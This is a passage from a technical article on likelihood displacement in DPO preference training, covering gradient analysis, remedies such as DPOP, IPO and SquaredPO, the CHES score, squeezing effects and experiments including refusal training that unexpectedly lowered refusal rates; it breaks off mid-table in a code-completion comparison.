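*InfoPO* (2025) and *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) claim that gradients become extremely large as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. This is true of the loss's slope with respect to that probability. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives the same extreme slope for whole responses, but finds that the token-level gradients for the chosen and rejected responses stay on the same scale. A very unlikely rejected response is therefore a poor explanation for numerical failure.

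### One free logit per response

Suppose each of the three responses had its own logit, which training could change without affecting the others. The gradient of the chosen response's log-probability would be $1-\pi_w$ for its own logit and minus each other response's probability for that response's logit. Subtracting the corresponding gradient for the rejected response cancels all the probabilities:

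$$\nabla_z\big[\log \pi_w - \log \pi_l\big] = (1,\,-1,\,0)$$

The three entries are for the chosen, rejected and other responses. A DPO step therefore raises the chosen response's logit by some amount $a$, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the other alone. This multiplies the chosen response's probability by

$$\frac{1}{\pi_w + \pi_l e^{-2a} + \pi_o e^{-a}}$$

The denominator is below 1 for any positive $a$, so the chosen response must become more likely. If training continued until the rejected response's probability fell to 0.0001, the chosen response's probability would be about 0.987. With free logits, DPO would never reach the policy in which the chosen response's probability falls to 0.2.

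An SFT step on the same logits raises the chosen response's logit by an amount proportional to $1-\pi_w$ and lowers every other response's logit in proportion to that response's probability. SFT therefore implicitly contrasts the chosen response with whatever else the model is likely to write. The table compares the two methods when each step raises the chosen response's logit by 0.5.

| State | Chosen | Rejected | Other |
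|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| After an SFT step | 0.477 | 0.233 | 0.290 |
| After a DPO step | 0.459 | 0.169 | 0.372 |

SFT takes probability from both alternatives to the chosen response, while DPO takes most of it from the rejected one. If the model usually writes the bad answer, SFT already lowers its logit substantially. If the bad answer has a probability of 0.001, SFT hardly changes its logit, but DPO lowers it as much as it raises the chosen answer's logit. Explicit contrast should therefore help most when the bad answer is rare but still matters. This assumes that the model can adjust each response separately.

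### What shared parameters change

A real model uses the same weights for all its responses, so making one more likely also changes the others. A model with a single adjustable number $s$ can show this. Suppose raising $s$ by 1 raises the chosen response's logit by 1 and the other response's by 3, and leaves the rejected one's unchanged. The starting probabilities are again 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

Raising $s$ widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so DPO raises it. At $s=1$, the probability of the chosen response has fallen to 0.089 and that of the rejected response to 0.033, while that of the other response has risen to 0.878. The DPO loss has improved from 0.693 to 0.644, even though the chosen response has become less likely.

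SFT would lower $s$ instead, because the other response loses more than the chosen one. It would eventually raise the chosen response to 0.32, but it would also raise the rejected one from 0.30 to 0.45. Real models are far less constrained than this, so neither effect has to be so severe.

With many parameters, write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives the effect of one small gradient step on the chosen response:

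$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

The chosen response's probability falls when $g_w \cdot g_l$, the overlap between the two responses' gradients, is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be larger.

Running SFT first doesn't necessarily stop the chosen response from losing probability during DPO. If a chosen token has a probability of 0.9, the push on its own logit is only 0.1, while the push against a rejected token with a probability of 0.1 is 0.9. A confident model can therefore have a small $g_w$ and a large $g_l$. In Yin and colleagues' experiments with small code models, the chosen response lost probability even after SFT.

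Kim and colleagues found that training on a single pair gave roughly the result the free-logit calculation predicts, while training on many pairs made many chosen responses less likely. They attribute this to similarity between responses from different pairs. But *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that the chosen response can also become less likely when training on one prompt with one-token responses, so the drop doesn't require a large dataset.

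### Adding an SFT term

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, show that many preference losses share the same update directions and differ only in how they weight them. This makes several of the proposed remedies easy to compare. If a loss gives the chosen response's push a weight of $a$ and the rejected one's a weight of $b$, the chosen response falls when

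$$g_w \cdot g_l > \frac{a}{b}\,\|g_w\|^2$$

For DPO, $a/b$ is 1. The larger it is, the more overlap the chosen response can withstand.

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss. With an SFT coefficient of 1 and a beta of 0.1, $a/b$ starts at 21 if the SFT term sums over tokens, but at only 1.2 if it averages over 100 tokens. The summed version offers much more protection, but the two can look almost identical in a configuration file.

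In the three-response example, the summed version gives a total loss of 1.90 for the reference model and 1.99 for the policy whose chosen response falls to a probability of 0.2, so that policy correctly scores worse. With a coefficient below about 0.76, it would still score better than the reference. Any positive coefficient adds upward pressure on the chosen response's probability, but doesn't guarantee that it rises at every step or in every pair.

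The drawback is that the SFT term doesn't fade as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing the model towards the exact wording of the chosen responses. Cho and colleagues saw this when they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback. With plain DPO, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. Adding an SFT term with a coefficient of 1 drove the chosen responses' probability towards 100 per cent and moved the model far from the reference. A normal run would be much shorter, so this shows the direction in which the loss pushes the model more than the result users should expect.

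*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a run in which an SFT term may have kept the reward of chosen responses near zero. Their average reward stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while that of the rejected responses reached −14.2. There was no comparison run without the term, so it may not be the reason the chosen reward held steady.

Yin and colleagues vary the balance during training instead. Their loss is $\alpha$ times the DPO loss plus $1-\alpha$ times the SFT loss, where $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the chosen response's token probabilities. Training is mostly SFT while the chosen response is unlikely and mostly DPO once it is likely. If DPO then lowers that response's probability, the SFT share rises again. This removes the need to choose a coefficient, but the protection against such a drop weakens as the chosen response becomes more likely.

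### Penalising a fall in the chosen response

DPOP, or DPO-Positive, adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. Pal and colleagues proposed it in 2024. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(m_\theta - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\,-\beta\Delta_\theta(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. While the penalty is active, $a/b$ is $1+\lambda$, so a $\lambda$ of 50 makes the update mostly SFT until the chosen response recovers.

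With that setting, the policy whose chosen response falls to a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.52, much worse than the starting 0.693. With a $\lambda$ of 5, its loss is 0.453, so the penalty is too weak to make it worse than the reference. Even a strong penalty doesn't make the chosen response's probability rise. If that probability stays at 0.3 while the rejected response's falls to 0.0001, there is no penalty, and almost 0.7 of the probability can go to the other response.

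Cho and colleagues saw this problem in a toy task with four prompts and four responses to each. DPOP kept the chosen responses from becoming less likely, but one barely gained probability, and so did some responses outside the dataset. In their Qwen run, however, DPOP made the chosen responses more likely and kept the model closer to the reference model than DPO did. The toy network was tiny and randomly initialised, so the Qwen result is a better guide to practice.

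Their method, Bounded-DPO (BDPO), replaces the rejected response's current probability in the loss with a mixture of that probability and its reference value. Pushing the rejected response's probability down then lowers the loss by less and less. They prove that, with an equal mixture, the chosen response's probability can't fall below half its reference value. The proof covers a single pair and assumes that every update lowers the loss. Ordinary training uses many pairs, and some updates may not lower the loss.

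Cho and colleagues also compared the methods on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Each score below is the average of four accuracy measures.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 |

Each score comes from a single training run. With 541 prompts, differences of one or two points could easily be chance, so it is hard to conclude that any of these methods reliably improves instruction-following. DPOP scored slightly below DPO on the larger model. Protecting the chosen response's probability therefore doesn't ensure clearly better behaviour.

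*Gradient-Gated DPO* takes the other approach and reduces the weight on the rejected response. Halving that weight doubles $a/b$ but weakens the direct push against the behaviour the rejected response is meant to discourage.

### Pairs that share most of their words

Pal and colleagues found that DPO struggles most when the chosen and rejected responses are nearly identical, as Feng and colleagues report. *GAW-PO* (2026) also identifies pairs that differ in only a few tokens as a case in which the probability of the chosen response can fall. Changing only the word that breaks the rule isolates what the model should learn, but it produces pairs of this kind.

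The chosen and rejected responses have the same tokens and preceding text until they first differ, so their gradients cancel exactly up to that point. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that the gradients may not cancel afterwards, even on identical tokens, because the preceding text differs.

Suppose the chosen and rejected responses differ early on but share a later word, which has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.6 in the rejected one. If the two contexts are so similar that the model can only adjust this word's logit in both at once, the chosen response pushes the logit up by $1-0.9=0.1$ and the rejected response pushes it down by $1-0.6=0.4$, for a net push of −0.3. When many shared words follow one early difference, these downward pushes can outweigh the upward push on the word that differs.

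The net push is positive when the word is more likely after the rejected wording than after the chosen wording, so near-identical pairs don't always cause a fall in probability. The calculation also assumes that the model can't distinguish the contexts, but a real model partly can.

The same calculation applies to the token that ends a response. If the model assigns a higher probability to stopping after the chosen response than after the rejected one, DPO can make the model less likely to stop. Otherwise, DPO can make it stop too soon. For Llama 3, Meta reported masking formatting tokens, including end markers, in both responses when calculating the DPO loss, because it had found that including them could cause repetition at the end of a response or abrupt stops.

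Masking removes the direct push on these tokens, but their probabilities can still change because other tokens affect the shared weights. It also prevents the DPO loss from teaching the model when to produce the end token, so it is a poor choice for a constraint such as "answer in one sentence". *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies masking to frequent tokens more broadly, starting from the premise that standard DPO multiplies every token's contribution by the same beta. However, a common word can be essential to a constraint. Masking "not", for example, could remove the difference between a refusal and a promise to help.

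*TAB-PO*, which deals with structured output such as JSON, adds an extra push for chosen tokens that the model isn't confident about. This includes tokens before the first difference between the chosen and rejected responses, which DPO doesn't push directly. The method requires a rule for deciding which tokens get the extra push.

*GAW-PO* addresses the overlap directly. It compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradients of chosen responses, both from the same pair and across the dataset, and weights the token accordingly. This could preserve more of the useful contrast than masking a fixed list, but it needs extra gradient information during training.

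### Preferences with no noise

The Bradley–Terry model behind DPO treats preferences as probabilities. If people preferred the chosen response 90 per cent of the time, the margin that minimises the loss would be $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.2$, which is a gap of 22 nats at a beta of 0.1. At 100 per cent the gap is infinite for any beta.

Azar and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2023. As Feng and colleagues summarise it, the penalty for drift weakens as preferences become more deterministic. Most datasets record one label per pair, so the chosen response always wins against its rejected counterpart. With a behavioural constraint this is usually deliberate, because the chosen response keeps the rule and the rejected one breaks it.

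Real runs stop long before the gap becomes infinite, so the infinite target matters mainly for repeated epochs on a small dataset. It doesn't explain a collapse in the first few updates, when the margins are still close to zero.

IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed as a remedy, gives each pair a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\Delta_\theta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

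At a beta of 0.1, the target gap is 5 nats. Beyond that, the loss rises and the gradient reverses, so training on a noise-free label no longer keeps widening the gap without limit.

IPO doesn't guarantee that the chosen response's probability will rise, because its loss also depends only on the gap. In the three-response example, the chosen response's probability can fall from 0.3 to 0.2 while the rejected one's falls to about 0.00135. The gap is then 5 nats and the IPO loss is zero, although the other response has a probability of almost 0.8. Before the gap reaches its target, $a/b$ is 1, as in DPO.

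The fixed target gap may also be too large for some pairs and too small for others. If a pirate answer's log-probability starts 200 nats below a normal answer's, gaining 5 nats will hardly change the model's output. Lowering beta raises the target for every pair, including any for which it was already too large.

### Changing the penalty for drift

RLHF's original objective penalises drift across all possible responses. *C2-DPO* shows that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises drift only on responses in the dataset. The best policy under this objective tends to make both the chosen and rejected responses less likely. Pipano and colleagues extended the result to a wider family of penalties, including nonconvex ones.

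In the three-response example, suppose beta is 0.1, the chosen and other responses each have a reward of 1, and the rejected response has a reward of 0.

| Penalty | Chosen | Rejected | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on all three responses | 0.43 | 0.00002 | 0.57 |
| KL penalty on the pair only | 0.11 | 0.000005 | 0.89 |
| Pipano and colleagues' penalty on the pair only | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

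The first two policies have the same margin of 1, so they have the same DPO loss, even though one makes the chosen response more likely and the other cuts its probability by almost two-thirds.

Each penalty is based on a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is a response's probability divided by its reference value. For the KL penalty, $f(t)=t\log t$, which is lowest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37. When an unseen response earns the same reward without a penalty, the best policy moves probability to it until the chosen response has only 37 per cent of its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues call a penalty displacement-resistant if its lowest point is at $t=1$ or above. They chose $f(t)=\frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at exactly 1, and named the resulting method SquaredPO. Its margin is

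$$\beta\left[\frac{\log x_1}{x_1}-\frac{\log x_2}{x_2}\right]$$

The SquaredPO paper describes its method as DPO with a beta that increases when a response loses probability. Early saturation may also explain part of its effect. At a beta of 0.01, if the chosen response's log-probability stays the same and the rejected one's falls by 5 nats, the SquaredPO margin is about 7.4. DPO would need a gap of about 740 nats to reach the same margin. The SquaredPO gradient for that pair therefore fades much sooner, which leaves less time for updates to shared parameters to lower the chosen response's probability.

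In the Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiment, chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell during the first epoch of DPO, 99.63 per cent kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs, compared with 4.21 per cent for SquaredPO. After one epoch, the two methods scored almost the same on MT-Bench (7.924 for SquaredPO and 7.925 for DPO), so limiting the loss of probability had little apparent effect on that score. The settings for SquaredPO had not been tuned.

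Pipano and colleagues prove that displacement resistance is necessary to keep the chosen response's probability from falling, but not that it is sufficient. SquaredPO's loss is nearly zero for a policy in which the chosen response's probability falls to 0.2 and the rejected response's falls to 0.0001, so that outcome is still possible.

SquaredPO also limits how much training can promote a good response. The expression $(\log x_1)/x_1$ peaks at $x_1=e$, when the log-probability of the whole chosen response has risen by only 1 nat. Raising its probability further reduces the margin and increases the loss. SquaredPO may therefore suit a model that already gives good answers fairly often, but it seems a poor way to teach a behaviour the model rarely shows.

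## Experiments that trace where the probability goes

The DPO loss allows a chosen response to lose probability, but only experiments can show how soon this happens and which responses gain it. The cleanest experiment trains on a single prompt with one-word answers, which makes noisy data and masking errors unlikely.

### One prompt and two one-word answers

*Unintentional Unalignment*, by Razin, Malladi and colleagues, reports this experiment. Earlier work had attributed likelihood displacement to limited model capacity, to multiple training examples or output tokens, or to the SFT stage before DPO, but even a small model has the capacity to learn one answer to one question.

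Razin and colleagues used prompts that each contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They first trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with one epoch of SFT to answer with a single token, such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Never". They then ran 100 DPO updates on one randomly selected prompt, with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. They did this ten times for each pair of answers and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose, so unstable training can't explain the results.

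In the table, an underscore marks a leading space, which makes a separate token.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token | Main gains by update 5 | Main gains by update 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | `Yes` | `_Yes`, `Yes`, `_yes` |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | `Yes`, `_yes`, `No` | `_No`, `_no` |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | `Yes` | `Yes`, `_Yes` |
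| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | `No` | `No` |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | `Yes` | `_yes`, `yes` |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | `Sure` | `Sure` |

The chosen token's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96 on average. These figures measure the drop from a high point to a later low point, so they can overstate the loss over the whole run. In OLMo's Yes-over-No runs, "Yes" had gained 0.87 by update 5, then lost most of that to versions of the word with a leading space. After 100 updates, "Yes" was still 0.18 above its starting probability, and nearly all the probability it had lost had gone to tokens that a reader would take as the same answer.

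The No-over-Never runs are more worrying. By update 5, "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability in OLMo, although both answers in the pair meant no. By update 25, the two versions of "no" with a leading space had together gained 0.99, so the model's answer was no again. Llama-3-8B's Sure-over-Yes runs also had a brief reversal. "Perhaps", "Maybe", "Never" and "No" were among the words that gained most at update 5, each in one run out of five, but "Sure" was well ahead in all five by update 25.

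By update 100, the tokens that had gained the most probability in all six cases were ones with the chosen meaning, so the reversals were temporary. But a normal DPO run may use each prompt only once, so it could end before a reversal is undone.

### How "Yes" can gain from "No" over "Never"

Razin and colleagues trace the reversal to the model's last layer. A language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding. Each token $v$ has its own vector $W_v$, and its logit is the dot product $W_v \cdot h$. To keep the analysis manageable, they treat $h$ as something training can adjust directly. A DPO step on a one-token pair then moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. This changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary:

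$$\Delta(\text{logit of } v) = a\; W_v \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

where $a$ is the size of the step. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, with the first measuring how negative a word is and the second capturing its tone. "Never" is more negative than "No", so $W_w - W_l$ points partly towards "Yes". With $a = 1$ and invented starting values, one step gives:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
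|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Never (rejected) | (1.5, −1) | −1.75 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened by 1.25 nats, as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained the most. The example keeps the token vectors fixed, but in practice training changes them too. This pushes the chosen token up, as in the free-logit calculation, so the token falls only if the effect through $h$ is larger.

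Measurements of the real token vectors partly support this. In all six cases, the component of $W_w - W_l$ perpendicular to the chosen token's vector was larger than the component parallel to it, so unrelated or opposite words can gain probability. But the imbalance between the two components doesn't predict the size of the fall. Gemma's No-over-Never case had by far the greatest imbalance, with a perpendicular length of 3.14 and a parallel length of 0.16, yet it had the smallest fall.

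### The CHES score

In a longer response, the model predicts each token from a different hidden embedding. Lowering a token in the rejected response also affects each position in the chosen response, roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two hidden embeddings. Raising the chosen response's tokens has a similar effect on its own positions. The exact effect depends on coefficients between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that more than 69 per cent of these were positive on average, and simplified the expression by setting them all to one. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

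$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

where $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the chosen response's tokens, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts more displacement. The formula resembles the gradient-overlap condition, but it needs only one pass of the model over the data and no gradients.

If $H_w = (3, 1)$ and $H_l = (2, 1)$, the score is $7 - 10 = -3$. If the rejected response is twice as long and $H_l$ doubles to $(4, 2)$, the score rises to $14 - 10 = 4$. Length has this effect because hidden embeddings tend to point in similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99 per cent of the dot products between responses were positive. One of the highest-scoring pairs had a 210-token chosen response and a 425-token rejected one. A dataset designed to train brevity by rejecting long answers would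 have the same length imbalance, so it might be especially prone to displacement.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained the three models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. Each group provided 16 updates in batches of 32, again at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. On UltraFeedback, for the models they plotted, the score perfectly ranked the groups by how the probability of chosen responses changed, from the largest loss in the highest-scoring group to a gain in the lowest-scoring one.

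Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement. This is evidence against the simple rule that similarly worded pairs cause displacement. In the groups based on edit distance, chosen responses usually became more likely, so displacement isn't inevitable in the first 16 updates on ordinary data.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

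The same work includes an attempt to train in a behavioural constraint, refusing unsafe requests. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests, each wrote two answers to about 370 unsafe training prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal over another.

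After one epoch of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. In one example, Llama originally wrote two refusals to a request for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. After DPO it wrote the email, which was a serious failure, but the text was still fluent English.

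Razin and colleagues tried three remedies, all of which avoided the fall in refusals:

| Training | Gemma: change in chosen log-probability | Llama: change in chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The filter used a length-adjusted version of CHES and raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability. Presumably much of that probability went to other refusals, so a falling `logps/chosen` is a poor measure of whether the model has kept the rule.

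The filtered run also involved much less training. Five per cent of 370 pairs is about 18, which would fit in one batch of 32. If that run also lasted one epoch, it made a single update, compared with 12 for the full dataset. Filtering still worked with up to 15 per cent of the pairs, or about two updates, and failed beyond that. Training on a random 5 per cent would show how much of the benefit came from CHES and how much from making fewer updates.

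Other results support the explanation based on similar pairs. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher scores than mixed pairs, and training on either type alone also lowered refusal rates. The human-labelled pairs always contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, and training on them caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusals. That run used a learning rate five times lower, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the results still suggest removing pairs in which both responses keep the rule or both break it.

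### When the likeliest token gains

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a different way for responses to lose probability, the squeezing effect. When training only lowers a rejected token's probability, that token's logit falls by $c(1-\pi_l)$ and every other token's logit rises by $c$ times its own probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest boost. The table shows one step with $c=2$ from two starting points.

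| Token | Unlikely rejected token: before | After | Likely rejected token: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest other token | 0.80 | 0.945 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Chosen | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Another token | 0.09 | 0.026 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

When the rejected token starts at a probability of 0.01, lowering it frees almost no probability for other tokens. The most likely token still gains 0.145, mostly from tokens that training wasn't intended to lower. When the rejected token starts at 0.50, the chosen token gains instead. This is a reason to use on-policy rejected responses, because a response that the model wouldn't write contains more unlikely tokens.

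In DPO, the upward push on the chosen response cancels these side effects only while the two responses share the same preceding text. After they first differ, training lowers the probability of each rejected token in a context where nothing directly raises a chosen one, so squeezing can occur there. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated when training applies both pushes to whole responses.

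They report that none of the responses they tracked became more likely during DPO, including variations on the chosen and rejected ones. The most likely next tokens gained the probability those responses lost. The researchers suggest this might make a model repeat phrases. This is the clearest explanation of how the DPO loss leads to broken text, though it is partly a hypothesis.

The one-prompt experiments suggest that squeezing and likelihood displacement are different, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as the same thing. Llama's "Yes" was the most likely token when its probability reached 0.99, so squeezing alone should have protected it, but its probability fell to 0.03. The chosen and rejected tokens also had identical preceding text, so the squeezing terms cancelled. Explaining these results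 requires the account based on token vectors.

Later work has extended the squeezing account and disputed its cause. *SPS* (2026) makes the same argument for whole sequences in reinforcement learning, so the problem isn't unique to DPO. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies image-and-text models, attributes squeezing to rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart from the chosen ones. The DPO loss gives these pairs less weight, but often not little enough to make their gradients harmless. On this view, squeezing is a fault in how DPO controls the push against rejected responses, and preference training could avoid it.

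*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a stronger claim, that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely, but they became more likely in the low-CHES groups and with the human-labelled refusals. If responses come from the reference model, their average log-probability change equals minus a KL divergence, which can't be positive. That average covers everything the reference model might write, so the chosen responses can still become more likely.

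### Results on ordinary preference data

*3D-Properties* uses a toy model, a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses gained probability early in DPO, then lost it to the unseen ones. The decline was mildest when both chosen and rejected responses started out fairly likely, as on-policy responses would. Training repeated the same data for hundreds of epochs, which exaggerates the effect compared with a normal run.

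The main tests with real models used maths problems and two sizes of Baichuan2, a Chinese-English model. For on-policy pairs, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight answers the model had generated. For off-policy pairs, the chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions and the rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B. The scores are the percentages of test answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks.

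| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8 | 46.6 |

When both chosen and rejected responses were on-policy, switching only the rejected ones to off-policy lowered the smaller model's score by 8.8 points, while switching only the chosen ones lowered it by 4.3. Squeezing would produce this pattern, but the off-policy rejected answers also came from Qwen, a different and fairly weak model. DPO may have taught Baichuan2 to recognise Qwen's style instead of its mathematical mistakes.

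Off-policy data isn't always harmful, since the human-labelled refusals also came from other models. The refusal pairs that caused trouble were on-policy. The source of the two responses in a pair may matter less than whether they differ in the intended behaviour.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, measured displacement on held-out data. After they trained Llama 3-8B with DPO, both chosen and rejected responses in the UltraFeedback test set became less likely on average, so the effect isn't limited to particular sentences in the training data.

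Yang and colleagues also measured the SFT model's gradients on the test set. In 71.4 per cent of pairs, the chosen and rejected gradients pointed in broadly similar directions. Such an overlap is necessary for the chosen response's probability to fall, but not sufficient. Yang and colleagues attribute displacement largely to pairs whose responses have similar meanings, but in one of their two examples both responses are "Female.", and a pair of identical responses has no gradient to cause displacement.

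Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 epochs and found that the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability. They interpreted this as a shift towards responses unlike the training data. The shift may be smaller than that suggests, because the probability could have gone to good paraphrases of the chosen response, which also count as different responses.

The same model had scored 23.0 on IFEval after SFT, so DPO raised its score by about two points. Displacement wasn't tracked in that run, but the small gain fits with the many successful DPO models in which displacement is probably harmless.

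### How soon displacement appears

Displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments was faster than their small learning rates suggest. They used RMSProp, an optimiser that scales gradients much as Adam does but doesn't correct for its running average starting at zero. With PyTorch's default settings, the first update moves each weight by about ten times the learning rate. If a weight's gradient stays constant, five updates move it by about 32 times the learning rate, compared with five times under Adam.

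The table converts their updates into the number of Adam updates, at TRL's default learning rate of 10⁻⁶, that would move a weight the same distance. The conversions are rough because they assume constant gradients, PyTorch's defaults and no warm-up.

| Experiment | Learning rate | Updates | Equivalent Adam updates at 10⁻⁶ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, No over Never | 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | "Yes" gained 0.40 |
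| OLMo-1B, No over Never | 10⁻⁷ | 25 | 9 | "No" had almost disappeared |
| Groups of 512 pairs | 10⁻⁷ | 16 | 7 | High-CHES groups lost probability, low-CHES groups gained |
| Refusal pairs | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 | 280 | Refusals fell by 26 to 41 points |

Displacement can therefore appear within the first ten updates at an ordinary learning rate, at least when the data is one repeated pair or a set of especially troublesome pairs. The refusal experiment is weaker evidence of early failure. It ran for only 12 updates, but Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell, so the weights may have moved as far as they would in hundreds of updates at a lower rate.

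A lower learning rate delays displacement but does not necessarily prevent it. Razin and colleagues repeated the No-over-Never experiment with IPO at 10⁻⁸. In OLMo, "Yes" had gained only 0.05 by update 5 but 0.50 by update 25, and the versions of "no" with a leading space had taken over by update 100. DPO had gone through the same sequence faster. The two runs also used different losses, but their similar paths suggest that the data determined where the probability went and the learning rate mainly determined how fast.

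Squeezing probably takes longer to become severe. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that it grows as DPO makes the rejected response less likely, so it should be worst late in a run. The toy model in *3D-Properties* had a similar delay, where the chosen responses became more likely early on and then declined for a long time. If the rejected responses are very unlikely from the start, squeezing could begin immediately.

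None of the early cases produced the gibberish that people report after a few DPO updates. The one-word answers were still mostly words, and the models that stopped refusing wrote fluent text. Displacement can explain a model that quickly starts doing the opposite of what its developer wanted. It could also explain text that becomes repetitive over tens or hundreds of updates. An excessive learning rate or a bug is a more likely cause of gibberish within the first few updates.

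To test this, someone could repeat a failed run with a tenth of the learning rate and allow ten times as many updates. If the text still breaks down at about the same margin, only later, the data or the loss is probably responsible. If the text stays intact at that margin, the original updates were too large.

### Small and large models

Displacement is not specific to small models. In the one-prompt experiments, Llama-3-8B, the biggest of the three models, had the largest fall. Its refusal rate also fell by 41 points, compared with 26 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The models also differ in their training data and tokenizers, so these results don't show that larger models are more vulnerable.

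Baichuan2 gives a fairer comparison because both versions are from the same family. Training on fully off-policy pairs lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 5.4 points and raised the 33-billion-parameter model's by 2.1. Poor pairs may harm the larger model less, but this compares only two models, both well above the small range. Showing that small size itself makes displacement worse would require training several sizes of one model on the same pairs, with the learning rate tuned for each size.

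## Installing a constraint from the same data with and without rejected responses

Comparing DPO with SFT shows what the rejected responses add if both runs start from the same checkpoint and use the same chosen responses. The learning rate also has to be tuned separately for each method, because a good rate for SFT is often far too high for DPO. The starting checkpoint needs to be scored on the same test as the trained models, because otherwise a method that hardly changes the model can look safe or useless depending on where the model began.

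None of the comparisons below meets all these conditions, but some of the gaps between SFT and DPO are large enough to be informative, and the details often suggest what caused them.

### Code completions with one right answer

Erfanian and colleagues also ran DPO and ORPO on the same 100,000 pairs in their code-completion study, where Qwen2.5-Coder models fill a gap in a file. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a term to the SFT loss that raises the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

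The table gives the percentage of completions that exactly matched the developer's code. Delulu, the paper's test for invented code, has 1,950 held-out problems. The other tests cover ordinary code completion.

| Test | Parameters | Untrained | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delulu | 3 billion | 45.9 | 58.7 | 13.3 | 59.7 |
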